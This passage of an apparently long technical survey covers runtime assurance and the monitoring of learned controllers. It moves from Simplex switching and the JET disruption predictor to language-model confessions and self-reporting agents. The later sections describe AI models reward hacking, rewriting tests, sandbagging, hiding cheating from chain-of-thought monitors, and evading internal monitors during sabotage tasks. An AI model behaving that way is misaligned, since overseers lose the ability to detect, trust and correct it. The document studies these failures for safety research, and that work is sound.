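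The original design is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues introduced in 1998 for upgrading control software on a running system. An unverified controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified backup can keep the system safe, although it may be slow or do nothing except stop. A decision module monitors the system's state and selects which controller is in control. Until the module switches to the backup, the unverified controller acts as it would alone, so Simplex can meet the conditional definition of non-interference but not the strict one.

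### How early to switch

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines the switching condition for learned controllers in mobile phone networks with three nested sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can bring the system back without leaving the safe set. The trigger set, usually smaller still, contains the states in which the decision module does not override the learned controller. Al-Eryani warns that engineers often confuse the first two sets, although a system that is currently safe may already be in a state from which the backup cannot recover it.

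Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a rack, and its backup is a brake that slows it at b metres per second squared. The robot is safe as long as it hasn't touched the rack. But stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the state is recoverable only if the rack is at least that far away. At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², that distance is 1 metre.

The decision module has to switch earlier than that, because some time d passes before the brake acts. The learned controller is still in charge during the delay, and since nobody has verified it, the designer must assume that it accelerates towards the rack as hard as the motor allows, at a. The robot then travels v·d + ½·a·d² and reaches a speed of v + a·d before braking begins. If the distance sensor can be wrong by e, the module must hand over while the measured distance is still at least

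v·d + ½·a·d² + (v + a·d)² / (2b) + e.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 1 m/s² and a sensor error of 0.1 metres, this comes to about 2.07 metres, about twice the braking distance. If the module switched when the robot was 1 metre from the rack, the robot could still hit it at nearly 2 m/s.

The delay includes computation time, relay time, the interval between checks, and any lag from smoothing the sensor data. Al-Eryani notes that a module that works out the state from its last L readings gets the state as it was L − 1 readings ago. With five readings at ten per second, that adds 0.4 seconds. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a module that did not allow for this lag switched at step 18, two steps after the system had left the safe set. A version that did allow for it switched at step 13 and kept the system safe.

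Reducing false alarms uses up the same margin, because a module that waits for stronger evidence lets the system get closer to the point where the backup can no longer recover it. The backup also needs more control over the system than the learned controller has, or it can't undo what that controller did.

### Switches for neural controllers

The switching condition doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network. Later designs are mostly attempts to make the arrangement less restrictive. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Neural Simplex, a 2020 design in which the safe side sends the neural controller limited information so that the controller causes fewer unnecessary handovers. Another design, Black-Box Simplex, drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and checks at runtime whether switching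 is necessary.

The decision module doesn't have to be learned, even if the controller is a neural network. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) start from a range that must contain the system's true state in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*. They calculate the possible sensor readings, then the highest and lowest commands the network could issue for any of those readings. From these commands they calculate the range for the next state, which they correct using the actual measurements. To find the extreme commands exactly, they treat each neuron as either on or off and use an optimisation program to search the combinations.

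If the whole range lies inside the safe set, the system is safe. If part of it lies outside, the monitor can't distinguish an unsafe state from a range that is too wide. Lan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control. It requires a mathematical model of the system and known limits on noise and disturbances. Engineers can write these down for a car's speed and following distance, but they have no comparable model of the images a camera will capture in a warehouse aisle.

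Designers use a learned decision module when only a classifier can recognise the hazard, as with the warehouse robot's person detector. Even a flawless backup does nothing if the detector misses the person. The original Simplex argument relied on both a verified switch and a verified backup, so a designer who uses a learned switch has to make up for the missing verification in some other way.

### Independent evidence, risk bounds and defaults

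One remedy is to give the switch evidence that the controller can't influence. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that breaks this rule, in which the decision module skips its checks when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that is confidently wrong then goes unchecked. Once the module has approved a list of actions, the controller's suggestions can shorten that list without harm.

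Al-Eryani gives a condition for how much independent sensing is enough. If up to q sensor channels may report arbitrary wrong values, the channels left after removing any 2q must still be enough to determine whether the state is safe. If all the sensors measure the same thing, 2q + 1 are needed so that the good ones outnumber the bad. Five airspeed tubes can therefore tolerate two bad ones. In the Copilot flights, the processors agreed on a wrong value when three were blocked.

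The module only has to determine whether the state is safe, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole state. In Al-Eryani's example network, the number of bad channels the system could tolerate rose from one to three when the safety rule concerned only the total load. The result assumes noiseless measurements and a module that never interrupts a system still inside its trigger set. It also takes q as given, although one smeared lens can corrupt several channels at once.

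A second remedy is to accept that the switch makes mistakes, measure them, and calculate the remaining risk. Al-Eryani describes Kaczmarek's upper bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period, which is calculated from a monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays. As a simplified example, suppose a controller creates one hazard per 10,000 hours, and the switch misses 1% of hazards and detects another 0.5% too late. That leaves 1.5 unhandled hazards per million hours. If the switch also raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and one needless stop in 100,000 causes an accident, false alarms add 0.1 accidents per million hours.

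The miss rate is the hardest of these figures to obtain. Conformal thresholds set on successful runs limit only false alarms, but *Closing the Loop* takes the opposite approach and bounds misses. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the chance of a miss is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the target miss rate, n is the number of recorded faults used for calibration, and TV is the total variation distance between the faults in the calibration data and those in service. With a 5% target and 99 recorded faults, the bound is 6% if the two distributions match. If they differ by 0.1, it rises to 16%. The engineers also have to collect 99 examples of the kind of fault they are trying to guard against.

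A third remedy is to switch to the backup whenever the module's own checks fail, for example because its data are stale or its sensors disagree. Al-Eryani's preferred module tracks every state consistent with the readings and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. In the simulation above, this module switched at step 13, while one that switched as soon as the readings became ambiguous did so at step 5. Both kept the system safe, but the earlier switch lost eight steps of useful work.

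Defaulting to the backup is sensible if the backup is safe in every state where the module might use it. A robotaxi that has just hit something has no such backup, because staying still and pulling over can both be dangerous. Anyone who can tamper with the sensors may also be able to force a handover. The default doesn't help when the classifier is wrong but passes all its checks, as might happen if the person detector misses a crouching picker.

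### Shadow mode at the JET fusion experiment

Engineers can also run the switch in shadow mode before they connect it. A well-documented example comes from the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment in England. JET was a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Occasionally a disruption occurs, in which the plasma escapes confinement and releases its energy into the walls within milliseconds.

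*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a disruption rate of 3–4% for routine runs at JET. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques* reports rates of about 20% in one operating mode intended for ITER, a larger reactor, and up to 80% in another. With enough warning, a control system can end the run gently or otherwise limit the damage.

JET's researchers built a predictor called APODIS, which reads seven signals, including the plasma's current, density and radiated power. It uses support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two kinds of example and measure how far a new case lies from it. Three of them examine recent data, and a fourth combines their distances to decide whether to raise an alarm. APODIS assessed the plasma every millisecond on JET's live data network, but at first its alarms didn't trigger any protective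 action.

The researchers had trained APODIS only on runs from before JET replaced its carbon wall with a more fragile metal one. The first row below comes from *Results of the JET real-time disruption predictor in the ITER-like wall campaigns*, and the second from a later evaluation that *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) cites.

| Runs with the metal wall | Disruptions predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
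|---|---|---|---|
| First three campaigns, 991 runs | 98.36% | 0.92% | 426 ms |
| July 2013 to October 2014 | 85.38% | 2.46% | 350 ms |

APODIS's first results were impressive for a classifier that had not been retrained for the new wall. But the share of disruptions it missed then rose from 1.6% to 14.6%. It missed about 57 of the 390 unintended disruptions in the second period. At the earlier rate, it would have missed about six. The kinds of run had probably changed, and a good score in shadow mode did not guarantee that APODIS would perform as well after such a change.

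JET did later connect APODIS, using its alarms to trigger protective action automatically.

In the second period, about 333 of roughly 359 alarms (93%) were correct, because disruptions were frequent. If disruptions had occurred in only 3.5% of runs, with the same error rates, about 56% of alarms would have been correct.

An alarm can also be correct but too late to use. JET needed at least 30 milliseconds to act, so *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* doesn't count alarms that give less warning. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses a 40-millisecond deadline for ITER and also tests deadlines of 10, 100 and 300 milliseconds, because protective actions take different amounts of time. It evaluates the predictor's risk score separately from the rule that turns the score into an alarm. This is useful for any learned switch, because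 a poor result may come from a weak predictor or a badly chosen threshold, which need different repairs.

Even with a complete record, researchers may disagree about what counts as a false alarm, for example when the plasma becomes unstable and then recovers. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reclassifies alarms near such instabilities as correct, which lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the success rate without any change to the detector. That seems right if the alarms only log the plasma's condition, but if they trigger a switch that ends the run, they cause needless stops.

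ITER's engineers are now considering similar software. *ITER RTF Disruption Predictor*, which Arranz presented in May 2026, describes work on running APODIS within ITER's real-time framework. A new shadow period at ITER would make sense, given how much the rates changed within JET. But it can reveal missed disruptions only if disruptions happen, and ITER needs to keep them below 5% of runs at its highest current.

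### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

Measured rates can also become outdated because the controller improves. Suppose a learned controller creates one hazard per 10,000 hours and its monitor has 99% coverage, so one hazard per million hours gets through. Engineers then retrain the controller, and it creates only one hazard per 100,000 hours. If the monitor catches only 80% of these, two per million hours get through, which makes the machine twice as dangerous as before.

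In general, if the old controller creates hazards at rate h₁ with coverage c₁, and the new one at rate h₂ with coverage c₂, the machine becomes less safe when

h₂·(1 − c₂) > h₁·(1 − c₁).

Here the new controller makes the machine less safe if coverage falls below 90%.

Coverage can fall without more hazards getting through. In a million hours, the old controller creates 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 99 of them. If retraining removed 90 of those 99 and changed nothing else, coverage would fall to 90%, but still only one hazard would get through. For two to get through, the new controller must create more of the hazards that the monitor can't handle. It might, for instance, learn to pass closer to people at higher speed, and so create hazards less often but leave less time to brake when it does.

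In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a camera-based neural controller at five stages of its training. The monitor was a separate program that did not use machine learning and relied on lidar to detect obstacles and brake. Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor and enabled its brakes two seconds before any crash, to see whether it would have prevented that crash.

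The fifth controller was safer than the second when each drove alone, but less safe with the monitor, at all four levels of traffic:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone (second, fifth) | Coverage (second, fifth) | Crashes per km with monitor (second, fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
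| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller had 26% fewer crashes than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more when both ran with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second controller and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth's average crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

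These controllers drove very badly, crashing every two or three kilometres without the monitor, and the study followed only one course of training. With the monitor, the fifth controller was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without claiming that it is common. The replay method also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, which a real one can do by braking needlessly.

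Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This takes a lot of work for learned systems that change often, and avoiding it was a large part of the appeal of a separate monitor. They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It plausibly would, because the controller would learn to avoid exactly the hazards the monitor can catch.

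### Replacing the controller without a new safety argument

Wan and colleagues work out when engineers can replace the controller and keep the old safety argument. At each step, their decision module computes a set of permitted actions without relying on anything the controller reports. If the controller's proposed action is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The controller must have no other way to send commands to the motors.

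The gate rarely knows the exact state of the world, so it keeps a set of states that are still possible and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The probability of breaking a safety rule during a run is then at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the set of possible states. Each ε is the chance that, at that step, the gate permits an action that its set should have ruled out, which is zero if the gate uses an exact calculation. η is the risk that remains after the design-time proof that the backup works. The bound is the same for every controller, including one whose actions are chosen to cause an accident. The original Simplex is a special case in which the state is known exactly and the switching rule is fixed, so only η remains.

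The gate must get the whole set right because a controller can propose another action after a rejection. Suppose a gate instead tests each proposed action separately and wrongly approves 5% of unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, a controller that keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50. This can happen without malice, since planners based on language models commonly generate several candidates or retry after a rejection.

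This approach avoids the coverage problem, because the gate has to be right about every situation that any controller might create. But Γ is much harder to establish than coverage. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal methods calibrated on one controller's runs don't establish Γ by themselves. A person detector that is reliable in the aisles the current policy uses could be much worse in the darker aisles a new policy uses more often. A small error rate per decision doesn't help much either, because at ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-million chance of error each time gives a bound of 3.6% on the chance of an error in an hour.

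They also prove a limit that applies to every such gate, learned or not. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the gate permits an unsafe action in the second state, β the chance that it refuses this action in the first, and δ the total variation distance between the sensor data from the two states. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the crouching picker example, the two states are an empty aisle and one with the picker in it, and the action is driving at full speed. If the sensor data are identical in both states, δ is zero. A gate that permits full speed no more than 1% of the time when the picker is there must then block it at least 99% of the time when the aisle is empty. With a sensor good enough to raise δ to 0.9, a gate with the same 1% limit could block full speed in an empty aisle as little as 9% of the time.

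Training can't remove this limit, but the designers can fence off the aisle so that the second state can't occur, set a speed that is safe in both states, or use the backup. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on a real or simulated machine.

### When the monitor may use the learned system's output

Keeping a monitor completely independent can make it too cautious. Bansal and colleagues developed Synergistic Simplex to reduce needless stops in an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which protects a self-driving car from obstacles that its neural network misses. Perception Simplex uses a lidar program that only checks whether something is there, so changing labels like those in the Tempe crash wouldn't have affected it. Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This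 gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time, provided the obstacle isn't moving towards it.

Perception Simplex always responds with a full stop, and it can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. The learned system does detect lanes, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues propose an exception that depends on how the output relates to the component under guard, which here is the learned obstacle detector:

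| Learned output | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither component depends on the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the guarded detector depends on it | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could affect both the detector and its guard |
| Downstream: it depends on the guarded detector | Route planning | Not in this design, because it would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

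Synergistic Simplex therefore brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those in lanes further away. If the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer reports the broken limits back to the planner and lets it try again. The safety layer overrides the planner only if the second plan is also unsafe.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each test. When the learned system ignored an obstacle in the car's lane, it crashed every time without a guard, while both guarded designs always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no design crashed. Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten, and the version with lane information completed seven. In a separate simulator, allowing the planner to try again let the car finish 29 of 39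 runs. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small, with stationary obstacles, no sensor failures and correct lane detection.

The proof covers only the case where the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the safety layer may detect the obstacle but place it in the wrong lane. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault by itself leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both components fail, the chance of unsafe driving is f₁ with Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these chances are 20%, 56% and 92%.

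Bansal and colleagues regard the higher risk as acceptable because neither design guarantees safety when both components fail, and because a car needs correct lane detection anyway. How reasonable this is depends on how often the two fail together. In their test, both outputs came from one neural network using the same camera and lidar data. The outputs count as independent because neither feeds into the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road could still cause both to fail. The experiments couldn't measure such joint failures because the researchers simulated missed obstacles by replaying driving commands from an empty road, which left lane detection working normally.

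## Language models trained to report their own misconduct

The safety layer in Synergistic Simplex uses some of the learned system's output but is a separate program. OpenAI has tried a design with no separate program, in which a language model reports its own faults. After answering a user, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether its answer followed the instructions. The faults are mostly misconduct, such as cheating on a test, ignoring an instruction or making up a fact.

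### Two outputs with separate rewards

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a grader scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader is often another language model, and it has to judge correctness, helpfulness, style and safety together. If the grader makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

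Manas Joglekar and other OpenAI researchers introduced confessions in December 2025 to make this behaviour visible. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that developers request a confession by sending the model a system message after it answers. The model then lists every stated or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores only the confession, for accuracy and completeness. This score does not affect the answer's reward, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

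*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the grader's tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If passing earns 1 point, the honest attempt earns 0.1 points on average and the trick earns 0.5, so training favours the trick.

Suppose the confession grader accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. The table compares separate rewards with a single blended reward, the average of the answer's score and the confession's score. Under the blended reward, the grader also reads the confession before scoring the answer, and scores the answer zero if the model has admitted to a trick.

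| After the trick, the model | Answer's own reward | Confession's own reward | Single blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45 |
| Denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.50 |

When the answer and the confession have separate rewards, admitting the trick raises the confession's reward without changing the answer's. The blended reward is higher for denial. In this example, honesty would have to make up more than 56% of the blended score for admission to score higher, which would leave less than half for everything else users want from an answer.

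Separate rewards for the answer and the confession favour admission whenever the grader accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues expect this to be usual, because a model that cheated deliberately can describe exactly how it did so. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The grader doesn't need the correct answer, so developers can use confession training on ordinary tasks.

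None of this discourages the trick, because it still receives more reward than the honest attempt. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour and doesn't claim that they prevent it.

### What the model admitted and what it missed

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to confess its misconduct, using relatively little computation and data. It tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, disobey instructions or invent facts. On average across these tests, the probability that the model committed a violation and did not admit it was 4.4%.

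OpenAI describes this figure as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then fails to confess. The share of violations it fails to confess is different and depends on how often it misbehaved. If the model broke instructions in 44% of the tests, it failed to confess one violation in ten, but if it broke them in only 11%, it failed to confess four in ten. OpenAI also reports that the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, which fits the 44% case better.

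OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to ambiguous instructions or to the model not recognising its mistake, and few to an attempt to mislead.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. After training, the model more often identified its misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, whereas before it had often expressed doubt about whether it had misbehaved. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because those confessions were already mostly correct.

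The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The test material included a warning that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. The reason matters most to a safety team, though, because a wrong answer alone could be an honest mistake.

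OpenAI also ran an experiment in which a weaker model graded both the answers and the confessions. The task specified how many words each sentence should contain, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the grader became worse at spotting wrong answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is probably the best evidence for rewarding answers and confessions separately, because the same flawed grader had opposite effects on the two. However, many kinds of misconduct are harder to admit and check than a wrong word count.

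### Separate rewards but shared weights

A model writes its confession after finishing its answer, so the confession can't change that answer. The answer depends on the user's prompt and the model's weights, while the confession depends on both of these and the answer. As long as the weights stay fixed, requesting a confession meets the strict definition of non-interference for that answer. But if the model continues working in the same conversation, it may read its confession and act differently. To preserve non-interference, developers have to remove the confession from the conversation before the model continues.

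Training is different because it changes θ. In simplified form, one training step changes the weights by

Δθ = s·(g_answer + g_confession),

where s is the size of the step and each g is the direction that would increase one of the rewards. OpenAI keeps the confession's score out of g_answer. But g_confession still changes θ, and the model uses the new θ to write its next answer. A linear probe avoids this problem because its training leaves the network's weights alone.

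Confession training could improve a model's answers, because a model that learns to check its work for a confession might also check it while answering. But any change, even an improvement, means that tests from before confession training no longer strictly apply to the model. Developers can measure the change by comparing the model's answers with those of a control model that had the same training without confessions. OpenAI trained such a control, but its post gives no result for the main answers. Even a small difference would be only weak evidence about larger training runs, and Barak and colleagues want to use confessions throughout OpenAI's reinforcement learning, with computation that grows in proportion.

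Developers could instead train a copy of the model to write confessions and leave the original unchanged, but the copy might have less information about how the original reached its answer. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in using the same weights for the answer and the confession, because the model can then draw on its activations from the answer, including reasoning that it never wrote down. They haven't yet measured how much this helps. They suggest testing it by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

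Dishonesty in a model's answers can also spread to its reports, because the same weights produce both. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, described experiments in which his group trained models to lie in their normal answers and to be honest in a marked block of text. The models told the same lies in the marked block, even though the group had rewarded only honesty there. Changing the block's writing style didn't solve the problem. The group had more success training the model's normal answers to be honest, which raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests. Marks still expects an honesty-only output to be possible, but harder to achieve than he first thought.

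Even a perfectly honest model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise. If it misunderstands an instruction in the same way when writing both the answer and the confession, the confession will report full compliance. The person detector in the warehouse has the same problem when it gives a crouching picker a score of 0.02. Confessions are therefore better suited to revealing deliberate cheating than the errors of perception that make a protective classifier dangerous. They also have a fixed format, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about.

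### Did training make the confessions more honest?

Marks also questioned whether OpenAI's results showed any gain in honesty. The model had no obvious reason to lie in its confessions during training, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before that training. He argued that training a model to be honest where it is already honest teaches it little. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, training a model to report its lies barely improved its honesty on other tests unless the training also made the model lie first.

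Barak agreed that OpenAI had chosen tests that caused bad behaviour in the answers, not lies in the confessions. Wu added that the team had checked the untrained model's errors and found no deliberate omissions there either. This answers Marks's question but also supports his main objection, because it means the training had little deliberate dishonesty to remove.

Marks first suspected that the model had merely learned to write what its grader rewarded. Wu replied that the grader used in training scored a confession's general accuracy, while a different grader used in testing checked whether the confession mentioned the specific misbehaviour in that test. Marks dropped the suspicion and suggested that the trained model had become more thorough. Wu thought this might be right but didn't rule out that the model had become more honest. He noted that longer confessions could contain more statements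 that a grader might count as an admission. On some tests, the model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

Marks and Barak also disagreed about the word-count experiment. Marks doubted that a model would become less willing to admit its tricks as it learned more of them, and thought its confessions might even improve without confession training. Barak expected their accuracy to stay level without that training, whereas OpenAI had seen it rise with it. Repeating the experiment without confession training would test these predictions, but OpenAI hadn't done so at the time of the exchange.

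Marks's objection seems right about the main tests. A more thorough report is still useful, whatever caused the improvement. But separate rewards matter most for a model that would otherwise hide its misconduct, and OpenAI's main tests contained little or no deliberate hiding.

### A tool for reporting during the act

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes training agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehave. Across 15 test environments, the training reduced GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. Unlike a confession, the report arrives while the agent is still working, so a person or an automatic switch could stop the agent. Lee and colleagues think self-reporting may be easier to teach than general honesty because it is a narrower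 habit.

### How a penalty teaches concealment

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can serve as a fault report, though it isn't meant as one. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored another language model, an agent learning to make incomplete software pass a set of tests. The agent sometimes cheated by changing or skipping the tests, and often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in its reasoning beforehand. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning and actions than when it could read only the actions.

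Penalising the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm can remove the incentive to cheat openly but leave a strong incentive to cheat covertly. Suppose a successful attempt, honest or not, earns 1 point and an alarm subtracts 1. An agent that writes down its plan to cheat triggers an alarm 90% of the time, so it averages 0.1 points, the same as an honest agent that succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that cheats without writing down its plan, and triggers an alarm only 5% of the time, averages 0.95.

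OpenAI found a similar pattern when it tried such a penalty. The penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one example, an unpenalised agent wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so. A penalised agent wrote several paragraphs about possible faults in the code, then replaced a test's check with a command that does nothing.

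That change would be easy to spot in the code, but in this experiment OpenAI gave the monitor only the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have evaded a monitor that also checked its actions. The result does support the earlier concern about the warehouse robot's log, since better behaviour and concealment both reduced the number of alarms.

Confessions avoid this incentive because training does not penalise the model for admitting misconduct. If developers used confessions to find misconduct and then penalised the answers that contained it, they would bring the incentive back.

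### Keeping written reasoning away from graders

After this experiment, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning. Companies that don't want users to see unsuitable reasoning can have a separate model summarise it. OpenAI tries to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that set rewards during training, but it has not always succeeded.

A check of past training runs found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the episodes for Claude Mythos and two other models.

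OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. The graders' scores were about the same with and without access to the reasoning, and monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and found no difference in monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, because a large effect would have appeared in these tests. But the tests could have missed a rare, important effect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only then. That would be about 15 episodes in every million, too few to change the average scores noticeably. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and developers would lose evidence that it had one. The reviewer put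 the probability of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the written reasoning. Redwood Research calls this spillover and warns that it could matter more than OpenAI's small accident. A new model can also pick up uninformative reasoning if developers train it on an older model's outputs.

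### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI was more optimistic before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning didn't seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI then used. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. A model that can't easily choose what to write in its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there.

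According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in tests, Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

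These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not that it hides misconduct in normal use. But according to the Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning was also less revealing in tests where OpenAI didn't encourage it to evade monitors.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, the number of alarms could also have fallen because Astra's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI's other tests, such as those of whether Astra stays within its permissions, are more useful here to the extent that they check its actions directly.

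Some of the decline may come from the model's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

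Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examine two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Better basic training and some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. Neither measure is a perfect guide, but Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This could happen even if no grader saw the reasoning during training.

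OpenAI has since put more weight on other evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes run first, then one model reviews the agent's work and another investigates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (late September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now checks monitorability during training and before deployment.

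Confessions could become more useful as written reasoning becomes less useful, since they also worked when the model wrote no reasoning. But they aren't yet a good replacement. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors confessions instead of reasoning, many monitors did worse, although confessions helped in some tests. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because several tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which isn't necessarily misconduct. A harder problem is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the confession, so a model that gets better at controlling one may get better at controlling the other.

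## Learning agents that can be stopped without learning from the stop

Training on fault reports can change how a language model behaves later, and stopping a machine that is still learning can change its later behavior too. An emergency stop should override what a robot is doing now. But if the robot's learning rule counts the stop as a bad outcome, the robot may also make different choices later, even when nobody presses the button.

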